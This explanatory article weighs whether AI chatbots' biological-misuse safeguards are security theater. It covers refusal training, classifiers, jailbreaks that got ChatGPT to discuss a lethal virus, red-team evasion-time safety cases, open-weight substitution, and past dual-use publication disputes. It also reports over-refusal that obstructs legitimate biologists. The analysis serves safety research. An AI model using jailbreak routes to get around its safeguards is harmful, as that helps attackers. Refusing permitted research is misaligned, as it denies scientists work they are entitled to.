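# Are biological-misuse safeguards on AI chatbots security theater?

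## What the safeguards do and what the critics say

AI chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can explain most of modern biology, and their developers try to keep them from explaining how to make a biological weapon. The companies train the models to decline dangerous requests, run automatic filters over conversations and watch accounts for signs of misuse. All such protections are model-level safeguards, whether they are part of the AI model or the service around it. Critics call them security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them.

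Biology worries developers more than most subjects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biologist by training, called it "by far the area I'm most worried about" in January 2026, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic found that Claude went from trailing world-class experts to comfortably beating them within a year on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The large developers have published safety policies that set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards.

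### What happens to a biology request

Some safeguards are built into a model before anyone uses it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, has published a taxonomy of safeguards that starts with training data, from which some developers remove the most hazardous material. Refusal training comes next. Staff assemble sample requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and train the model to imitate those replies. People then compare alternative answers, and developers use their preferences to train the model further. After this training, a model will usually decline to explain, say, how to acquire a dangerous pathogen. In the strict sense, a refusal is a response like this, which the developer trained the model to give. The Forum concedes that such training changes the model's behavior but not its underlying abilities.

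Developers therefore put classifiers around the model. A classifier is a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it judges dangerous. It can check a question before the main model starts work and check the answer on its way to the user. The first check seems to do much of the blocking. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) ran biological research tasks through 16 combinations of models and the software that operates them, and found that the most common trigger for a refusal was the provider's own filter, acting before the model had begun to reason about the task. So when a model appears cautious to a user, the question often never reached it.

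Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds such a filter. Staff write a set of rules, which they call a constitution, separating the biology the classifier should allow from the biology it should block. They use those rules to produce training examples, train the classifier on them, and check that it still flags harmful requests. Besides weapons, the blocked category includes "dual-use" work, which could serve a vaccine maker or an attacker, and a safety margin of requests that are very probably innocent.

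Some chatbots use a fallback, which passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In August 2026, when the classifier on Fable 5 flagged a request, Anthropic's system sent it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. A student whose request is flagged still gets an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one, and if the design works, an attacker doesn't get the information that mattered for an attack.

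The safeguards described so far check one exchange at a time. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many exchanges, such as a user who keeps probing for sensitive material without asking any single question that would set off a filter. The developer can then investigate, close the account or go to the authorities. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that the company had blocked the work although no law required it to.

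Some researchers need the help that the filters withhold, so developers have begun to offer trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organizations to describe themselves and their intended use, and directs those who want the company's most capable biology system to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. On the program's page, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

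This arrangement, which engineers call layered defense, puts several imperfect barriers in sequence, each meant to catch what the others miss. Most of the layers depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls, so that users reach it only through the developer's service. A model offered this way is called a closed model.

### Whom developers want to stop

The safeguards target only some dangerous biology. The Frontier Model Forum limits its taxonomy to severe, large-scale catastrophes, such as the creation and release of a bioweapon. No attack of that size has happened. The New York Times counts a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small. It reports that most experts still consider a major attack unlikely but fear one because an effective weapon could kill millions.

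The novices who worry AI developers usually have some science education, perhaps an undergraduate degree, but little laboratory experience. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which predates the current models, people with the least skill are more likely to pursue a known pathogen or toxin than a new one. CSET also points out that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, a fact that either side of the dispute can use.

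Trained scientists pose a different problem because they can judge whether an answer is any good, and a chatbot may fill in the specialties they lack. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, told the Times that he doubted the do-it-yourself attack scenario but was concerned about experienced people using AI. Anthropic also worries that sophisticated actors know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

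Anthropic argues that frontier models could speed up state weapons programs. It cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Some developers block users in countries under sanctions partly for this reason. But states have laboratories, staff and often their own AI models, so a chatbot's filter seems unlikely to be their main obstacle. Any benefit from the safeguards probably comes mostly from hindering individuals and small groups.

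### Where the phrase comes from

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, where he wrote that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in *Security Theater*, an entry on Barry Popik's word-history website). The term caught on as a description of airport checks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mother Jones (2009) quoted a stricter definition from Schneier, measures that make people feel safe "without doing anything to actually improve their security." His example was a guard who checks photo ID in an office lobby.

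*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) conceded that some security theater is worthwhile. Schneier described visiting friends in a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic ankle tag that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, and with some 4 million births a year, he put the odds at 1 in 375,000. He thought the tags were mainly there to calm the mothers, and he approved, because when people feel less safe than they are, inexpensive reassurance brings the feeling closer to the facts. He said the same of tamper-resistant packaging on medicines, which a determined poisoner can defeat. But he still thought most security theater was a bad trade-off, and that too much of it leaves people feeling safer than they are.

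Schneier's concession doesn't help the chatbot companies much, because it covers cases where fear exceeds the danger, and the companies themselves argue that the danger is serious and rising. If their filters do nothing, they are the kind of theater he continued to condemn.

### Who has applied it to AI

The best-known use of the phrase "security theater" against an AI safeguard concerned nuclear weapons, not biology. Anthropic had worked with the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and national laboratories on a classifier that distinguishes worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic said it was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing. Matthew Gault (2025) covered the plan for WIRED in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considered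 Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theater, according to the institute. She reasoned that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Khlaaf's argument applies poorly to biology. Weapons designs are classified, so a model may well have learned little worth hiding. But much of the biology that worries developers is in journals and textbooks that the models were trained on. A critic of biology filters therefore has to argue nearly the reverse of what Khlaaf said, that the model contains the information but anyone else can find it too.

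Biologists often complain about the filters, though seldom in Schneier's terms. Among those named, Eryney Marrogi, a medical student who has worked in biological engineering, seems to come closest in *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* (2026), but Marrogi was attacking proposed laws and the AI companies' lobbying for them, not chatbots' refusals. Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware does object to the tools themselves. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* (2026) quotes him as saying that his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "is one of frustration." His complaint is that the filters hinder legitimate work, which they can do while still stopping someone from misusing the tools.

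### The charge as four claims

The case for calling biology safeguards theater is strongest as a combination of four claims, which come from different people with different aims.

One criticism is that the information is already public. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post about open-source AI and bioterrorism, argues that a chatbot adds nothing to the danger if another source would serve with only a little inconvenience. Its example is gunpowder, which anyone can look up in an encyclopedia or learn about from the novel *Blood Meridian*. This is an argument from substitution, meaning that a blocked user can get equal help from another source, such as an unguarded model, a paper or a person. Developers sometimes make it too. When the Times showed Google a set of alarming Gemini conversations, a spokesperson replied that the information was publicly available and not harmful. A company that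 filters biology and then plays down what gets through strengthens its critics' case. Anthropic takes the opposite position on its own model, Fable 5, which it says could give an attacker significant uplift. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than with the best alternative, usually the internet.

Another claim is that refusals stop only people who would fail anyway. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University provides its scholarly basis in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. A user without training can't tell a sound AI-written protocol from a flawed one, and even a flawless protocol doesn't give them the skill to carry it out. Palacios made the same point by asking whether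 an amateur could take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. Engineering biologists at the University of Cambridge also think that instructions from a chatbot are unlikely to be enough for a usable weapon. These arguments are about how hard the biology is. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, an essay on a Danish threat assessment, goes further and argues that the filters are misdirected. It suggests that some guardrails stop only novices because the novice is the case that developers can easily measure.

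A simpler complaint concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Times reported that a standard jailbreak had led ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the paper that the safeguards are "like a flimsy wooden fence that is easy to overcome." Her criticism is that the safeguards are weak, which is usually a reason to strengthen them rather than to call them pointless. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has spent years probing chatbots for dangerous answers, wants the companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

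The last claim concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter, so the maker can neither monitor nor recall them. *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026) notes that the company behind a closed model can see what users ask and add filters, while a downloaded model has no central monitoring. The post estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by roughly three months on average, and presents this as a biosecurity problem in its own right. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026), by an anonymous biologist who opposes restrictions, instead argues that, with Chinese models available, regulation would delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year. *AI Biorisk*, an essay against mandatory rules for AI models, argues more generally that software is a form of knowledge and spreads like one. Both pieces are about laws, but their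 reasoning applies equally to filters that companies adopt voluntarily.

Public information and open-weight models would undermine even a perfect filter, whereas better engineering might fix easy jailbreaks. Together, these objections seem to imply that the filter prevents no attacks. A novice gives up when the model refuses but would have failed in the laboratory anyway. A trained scientist could have succeeded, and can get the same help from a jailbreak, the literature or a downloaded model. A state program never needed the chatbot. This argument holds only if almost nobody has enough skill to use the help, would get better help from the guarded model than from any other source within reach, and would quit, slow down or get caught if it refused.

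## How to tell theater from partial protection

Whether enough such people exist is a question of quantity, and a simple formula keeps the critics' claims apart. For one group of would-be attackers, such as novices working alone or trained scientists, the effect of a safeguard is roughly:

attacks averted per year = N × u × b × (1 − s) × d

N is the number of attempts the group makes in a year, u is the share of those attempts that rely on a guarded model, and b is the share of those that the safeguard blocks. A share s of the blocked attackers find a substitute that is just as good, and the remaining 1 − s are left with something worse. The last variable, d, is the fall in an attacker's chance of success after losing the help, so an attacker whose chance drops from 3 percent to 2 percent has a d of 0.01. The drop has to be in absolute terms because the size of a relative change depends on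 the starting level. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the formula. Suppose a group makes 100 attempts a year (N = 100) and half of them rely on a guarded model (u = 0.5). The safeguard blocks 80 percent of those 50 attempts (b = 0.8), or 40. In 60 percent of the blocked attempts, the attacker finds an equal substitute (s = 0.6), which leaves 16 without one. If losing the model's help lowers the chance of success in each of those 16 by one percentage point (d = 0.01), the safeguard averts 0.16 successful attacks a year, or about one every six years.

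Each group needs its own calculation, because the people best able to use the help are probably also best at getting around a filter or finding another source. In a hypothetical split, 90 of the 100 attempts come from novices, whom the filter usually stops (b = 0.9, s = 0.4) but who lose almost nothing (d = 0.0001). The other ten come from trained scientists, who often get past it (b = 0.3, s = 0.8) but lose a good deal when they don't (d = 0.05). With u still at 0.5, the safeguard averts about 0.017 attacks a year, most of them by scientists. Averaging the factors over all 100 attempts first would give 0.12, about seven times the correct figure.

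The factor d is the hardest to measure because it concerns the whole attack, not just the laboratory work that an uplift trial can test. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and skilled amateurs. In its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought that uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set credible baselines.

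### How one factor can cancel the rest

Each of the four criticisms is in effect a claim that one factor is near the value that would make the safeguards worthless. Public information and unskilled attackers both put d near zero, easy jailbreaks push b toward zero, and good open-weight models push s toward one. The table takes the example above and changes one factor at a time.

| Criticism | Factor | Value in the example | Value if the critics are right | Attacks averted per year |
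|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is public | d | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| Refusals stop only people who would fail | d | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Jailbreaks nearly always work | b | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Open-weight models are as good | s | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.008 |

(A published article that served as well as the chatbot could also count as a substitute, under s. It is simpler to put everything on the open internet under d, because uplift trials compare chatbot users with internet users. What matters is not to count the same article twice.)

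A single factor near zero is enough to make the measure theater, because the factors multiply. If 98 percent of blocked attackers find an equal substitute, even a perfect filter would avert only 0.010 attacks a year instead of 0.008, so heavy spending on resisting jailbreaks would achieve very little. Several criticisms that are each only partly right can also greatly reduce the benefit together. If the filter blocks half as many attackers as in the example, the share of them without a substitute is half as large, and the lost help matters half as much, the number of attacks averted falls from 0.16 to 0.02 a year.

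Developers make the same argument about d when they say a model needs no special protection. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do enough to be dangerous. If it can't argue that, it has to show that its safeguards control the danger. If the critics are right that d is near zero for every group, a developer could make the inability case and switch the filters off.

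### Leaks, harm and cost

A safeguard can reduce attacks even if some attackers get past it. In the example, if b drops from 0.8 to 0.4, most attackers get through, but the safeguard still prevents 0.08 attacks a year, half as many as before. A successful jailbreak proves only that b is less than one. To prove that b is near zero, a critic would have to show that nearly everyone in the group could find a working jailbreak and would keep trying long enough to get useful help.

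Whether a small benefit counts as "little or nothing" depends on how much harm an attack would do. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains what seems to be the published model closest to the formula. It covers only a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model divides the population into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. For each group, Righetti estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of those would try, and how many the authorities would stop, then factors in the chance of an epidemic and the likely deaths.

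Righetti then asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. That means 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss Righetti puts at about $100 billion. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90 percent range for the 1 percent figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model reached similar or slightly lower medians.

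Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would take off, so a 1 percent annual chance of an epidemic implies roughly one attack every 20 years. The example's 0.16 averted attacks a year is therefore far too high for this threat. But Righetti's central estimate is that an attack that takes off would kill 2.5 million people, so a safeguard that averted only one attack in a thousand years would still save about 500 lives a year in expectation. The same safeguard would be nearly worthless against an attack that could kill five people.

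A safeguard that prevented one percent of the increase Righetti describes would be worth about $1 billion a year. If the cost of running it and of the legitimate research it obstructed came to more than that, the safeguard would not be worth having, but it would not be theater, because it would still provide some protection.

### Compared with what?

Both s and d depend on what else an attacker could use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centers the argument over open-weight models on that comparison. It focuses on marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Its framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defenses, and then looks for evidence that open models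 increase the risk. The last two steps are to consider how easily society could defend itself and to state the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study identified a threat but didn't establish the existing risk or provide evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the danger. In their own preliminary analyses, they found low marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people.

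One can judge a safeguard by estimating how much risk it removes, given everything else within an attacker's reach. Kapoor and colleagues wanted closed models to face the same scrutiny, rather than have their safeguards taken on trust. They also acknowledged that their framework cannot weigh benefits against risks or deal with threats that nobody has thought of. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote, later called for more precise threat models and experiments with clear controls.

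The choice of baseline can determine whether a filter looks like theater. Suppose two companies offer equally capable chatbots and attackers are happy to use either. If only one company installs a filter, everyone it blocks goes to the other, so s equals one and the filter averts nothing, whichever company installs it. If both install filters, s might fall to 0.6, as in the example, and together the filters would avert 0.16 attacks a year. Each company could therefore correctly calculate that its filter would be useless on its own and leave it off, even though installing both would prevent some attacks.

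Some companies already reason this way about their rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

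Williams and colleagues doubt that substitution is as complete as this reasoning requires. For it to be complete, attackers would have to know that the less protected model exists and what it can do, and be able to switch to it easily. Moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model may take computing power and technical effort. Using both models together would also have to be no more useful than using either alone, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely. These points suggest that s is often below one, even where a model of equal ability is available. They don't show how far below, and a determined attacker has a strong reason to look for a less protected model.

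If developers keep comparing new models with whatever is already on the market, each release can look safe while the total danger grows, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) points out. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep," but notes that a fixed historical standard could handicap a careful developer whose competitors ignore it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still use different and inconsistent baselines.

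### What a filter can recognize

Even without jailbreaks, b may be low. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on facts it doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, is otherwise an ordinary email. The danger is in the linked web page, which the model writing the email never sees. Similarly, a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask general biology questions, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of giving no help.

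Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers try to use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners. In biology, an obvious candidate is the companies that make DNA to order, which can check their customers and the sequences they request.

This is a good argument against expecting a filter to catch everything, but a much weaker one for thinking filters catch nothing, since some requests reveal their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse isn't useless, and they consider it far easier to identify misuse afterward from an account's whole history than to judge each question as it arrives. In 2024 they complained that developers had published hardly any evidence about how well such monitoring worked. The five cases Anthropic reported in 2026 show that monitoring finds some people, but not how many it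 misses.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Experts seem to want both kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

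This is weaker evidence for the filters than it looks, because the figure covers both measures at once and doesn't show how much of the fall comes from the chatbots. The scenario also required the most advanced models to be closed, so the experts were told to assume away much of the problem with s in the formula.

### From filter tests to risk

A company can measure how long testers take to beat its filters, but converting that time into a level of risk takes further work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer might do it. They treat a safeguard mainly as a source of delay. A novice who would need ten weeks with an unguarded model might need sixteen with a guarded one, so someone willing to spend only twelve would give up before succeeding.

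The developer first pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get around the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The testers may reword the requests and start with the easiest. The developer records how long they take and adds time for each account ban they would have suffered. Specialists then estimate how much time real attackers would be willing to spend and how their chance of success grows with it. The annual risk is:

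R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how attackers' willingness to spend time is distributed, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The safeguards change only p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time with an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q. With safeguards the attacker also needs the evasion time E(r), so:

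p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. To decide whether the product is safe enough, the developer compares the risk from the guarded model with the risk if it had released no model. Testing for theater requires comparing the risk from the guarded model with the risk from the same model unguarded. A model that was harmless without its filters would do well on the developer's comparison even if the filters did nothing. Clymer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting with a model already known to be able to give meaningful help.

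The paper lists six assumptions behind the calculation and says that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption is that novices keep making the same requests in the same order and just spend longer evading the safeguards. A real novice might give up and download another model, and the calculation has no separate term for that. It also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Trained scientists would need a separate analysis.

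The method allows for safeguards that suddenly fail. In one simulation, a jailbreak appears that works on every request, and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still have a lot of work to do. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would be in time, but not if an attacker could do the damage within days or needed only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters," and the three-month figure depends on example values.

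### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes the number of attempts, N, as given, so it leaves out anyone who never tries. The Frontier Model Forum notes that checking users' identities may deter people from seeking weapon designs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of suspension or prosecution might do the same. Deterrence would lower N, but nobody can count the people who stayed away. The formula also does not count arrests that result from investigating a suspicious conversation, which could stop an attacker who had both a jailbreak and a good substitute.

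A safeguard can also make an attack less deadly without making it less likely. Righetti estimates that if AI also helped people discover new dangerous viruses, expected deaths from lone attackers could rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000. A filter that withheld only that kind of help might greatly reduce the damage while leaving d almost unchanged for someone working with a known virus.

Other omitted effects count against the safeguards. A filter that blocks vaccine researchers could leave society less able to cope with an outbreak. And if officials trusted the filters so much that they neglected to regulate DNA suppliers, the filters could make an attack more likely even while blocking some attackers.

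## Is the dangerous knowledge already public?

Critics who say the information is already public mean that the internet would serve an attacker as well as a chatbot, which would put d close to zero. But "public" can mean at least four things: that someone has published a fact somewhere, that a person without training can find it, that this person can tell the correct version from outdated or wrong ones, or that someone has already combined it with everything else the task requires into a usable whole.

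Gunpowder, the example in *Propaganda or Science*, is public in all four senses. It is easy to find, centuries of use have tested the recipe, and there isn't much else to know. Much of the biology that worries AI developers is published too, but it is spread across many papers that specialists wrote for one another.

How much a critic has to show depends on the attacker. A trained virologist can search the literature, judge it and combine it, so publication alone may be enough, although a chatbot might still save time. For a novice, the argument requires the knowledge to be public in all four senses, because papers can't replace a chatbot for someone who can't find, judge or combine them. A critic may be right that the novice would fail in the laboratory anyway, but that argument is about skill and would hold even if nothing had been published.

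A chatbot may not do those things well either. According to *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, Denmark's 2026 assessment of biological threats warns that chatbots make things up, so someone who already knows the answer has to check what a chatbot writes.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare dangerous facts to puzzle pieces. A piece matters less while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. They think a fact's danger also depends on who is likely to misuse it. Publishing an easily discovered fact changes little if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they would work it out themselves, but it can be risky if they are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would not.

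### Two decades of argument over publication

Biologists were arguing about what to publish long before chatbots existed. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern," such as making a microbe more lethal or a vaccine useless. It proposed that biosafety committees at some 400 American institutions approve new experiments of these kinds in advance. It left decisions about publication to scientists themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and recommended a national advisory board. The committee thought that rules for American researchers alone would have little effect, because the information and tools were already so widespread.

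The new board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, faced its most controversial case in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication.

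Opponents of publication feared that the full results would make it much easier for someone to create a damaging flu strain. Supporters replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues note that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus had turned up in natural strains, but not all in the same one. The individual mutations were already public knowledge, and the dispute was about the combination.

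The board soon changed its mind. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then looked at revised manuscripts, concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and agreed. One member, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international channel for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted the job. So the board reversed itself only partly because of how it judged the risk. AI companies now run trusted-access programs that try to do roughly the same job of getting sensitive information to the people who need it.

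The next big dispute was over horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus that doesn't infect people. Ryan Noyce, David Evans and a colleague made horsepox from synthetic DNA, hoping it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, and published their account in January 2018. Critics objected that the paper would help anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated.

Noyce and Evans (2018) argue in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that the world is full of talented scientists who "do not need a blueprint." They argue that everyone else would lack the training, insider knowledge and facilities, and that published methods leave out details that experts take for granted. Critics of chatbot filters similarly argue that anyone skilled enough to use the information doesn't need it, while others couldn't use it. This argument is weakest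 for people in between, such as a competent scientist from a neighboring field who could eventually succeed but would be glad to avoid the false starts.

DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, were fairly relaxed about the paper. They wrote that much of the information was already in the literature and that the account was not a recipe for smallpox. But they thought it offered general guidance to experienced people, who would still have to spend more time and money on the remaining problems.

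Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought publishing the horsepox work was a mistake even if, as some virologists said, it was no great technical advance. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), he objected to putting the full details "in one manuscript," an objection that holds even if every step had already appeared elsewhere. The work may not have surprised virologists, but Inglesby quoted Drew Endy, a leading expert in the adjacent field of synthetic biology, who said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do.

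Kevin Esvelt, the MIT geneticist, was more worried about attention. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) acknowledged that specialists already knew such a virus was within reach. Most other people would not have made the connection until news articles explained it. A search engine is little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Yet Esvelt also gave the critics some of their best evidence. Anyone with an internet connection, Esvelt complained, could look up the genetic sequences of viruses that might kill millions, and certain Wikipedia articles conveniently summarized worse things. Esvelt deliberately gave no references for that passage.

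Nobody in these disputes measured whether publication had changed the risk. Each side reasoned from its beliefs about likely misusers. Lewis and colleagues do describe a documented case of secrecy going wrong. In 2013, researchers reported a new form of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins supposedly couldn't neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. That limited the number of laboratories able to work on a treatment. When other groups finally received samples, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins, so the precaution may have prolonged a false alarm.

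### Knowledge that nobody has published yet

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a proposal in the journal *Science*, assumes that some of the most dangerous biological knowledge is not public. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed a call to keep AI from being used for bioweapons. The call, which followed a conference marking 50 years since biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the safety of genetic engineering, asked for controls on access to data. As the paper's abstract makes clear, twelve researchers, four of whom had joined the call, then proposed specific restrictions. The larger group did not endorse those restrictions, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* gives the impression that it did.

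A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the scheme, which would sort biological data into five levels. The lowest level, which contains the vast majority of the data, would stay open to everyone. The highest covers measurements that could teach an AI model what makes a potential pandemic virus more contagious, more severe or better at evading immunity. To use the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure facility instead of downloading anything, and staff would check the results before releasing them. An independent board would write the rules, scientists could appeal its decisions, and the restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

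The rules would apply only to newly created data, which is a large concession to the critics because data already in circulation would be left alone. The argument for guarding future data is that leaving data out seems to make a difference. When developers excluded certain viral data from ESM3 and Evo 2, two models trained on proteins and genomes, the models did worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 improved at some of these tasks after researchers trained it further on the kind of data its developers had left out. An exclusion therefore works only as long as others can't obtain the data and train the model on it.

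The evidence is preliminary, as the authors acknowledge. Some models make useful predictions from ordinary genetic sequences alone, and if that becomes common, the five levels would have to change. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described the scheme as a proposal.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who worked on both papers, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern. Still, the proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that all dangerous knowledge is already public. That claim is much stronger for known pathogens than for new ones. A chatbot can't repeat measurements that nobody has made, but it might help a scientist work toward them.

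### What the documents leave out

Even a complete library of published methods would omit tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel are among the scholars best known for stressing its importance in weapons programs. The horsepox dispute offered some support for their view, as both the scientists who made the virus and DiEuliis and Gronvall said that methods sections are not step-by-step instructions.

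The standard historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological program the most extensive known program of any non-state group. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and CTC Sentinel (2026) puts its donations at hundreds of millions of dollars. The head of the biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a physician.

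Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. By his team's count, it tried to carry out six or more biological attacks from 1990 to 1995, using botulinum toxin in five of them and anthrax in another. No one seems to have fallen ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. Most likely, the group never had a dangerous strain of either organism. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 13 people.

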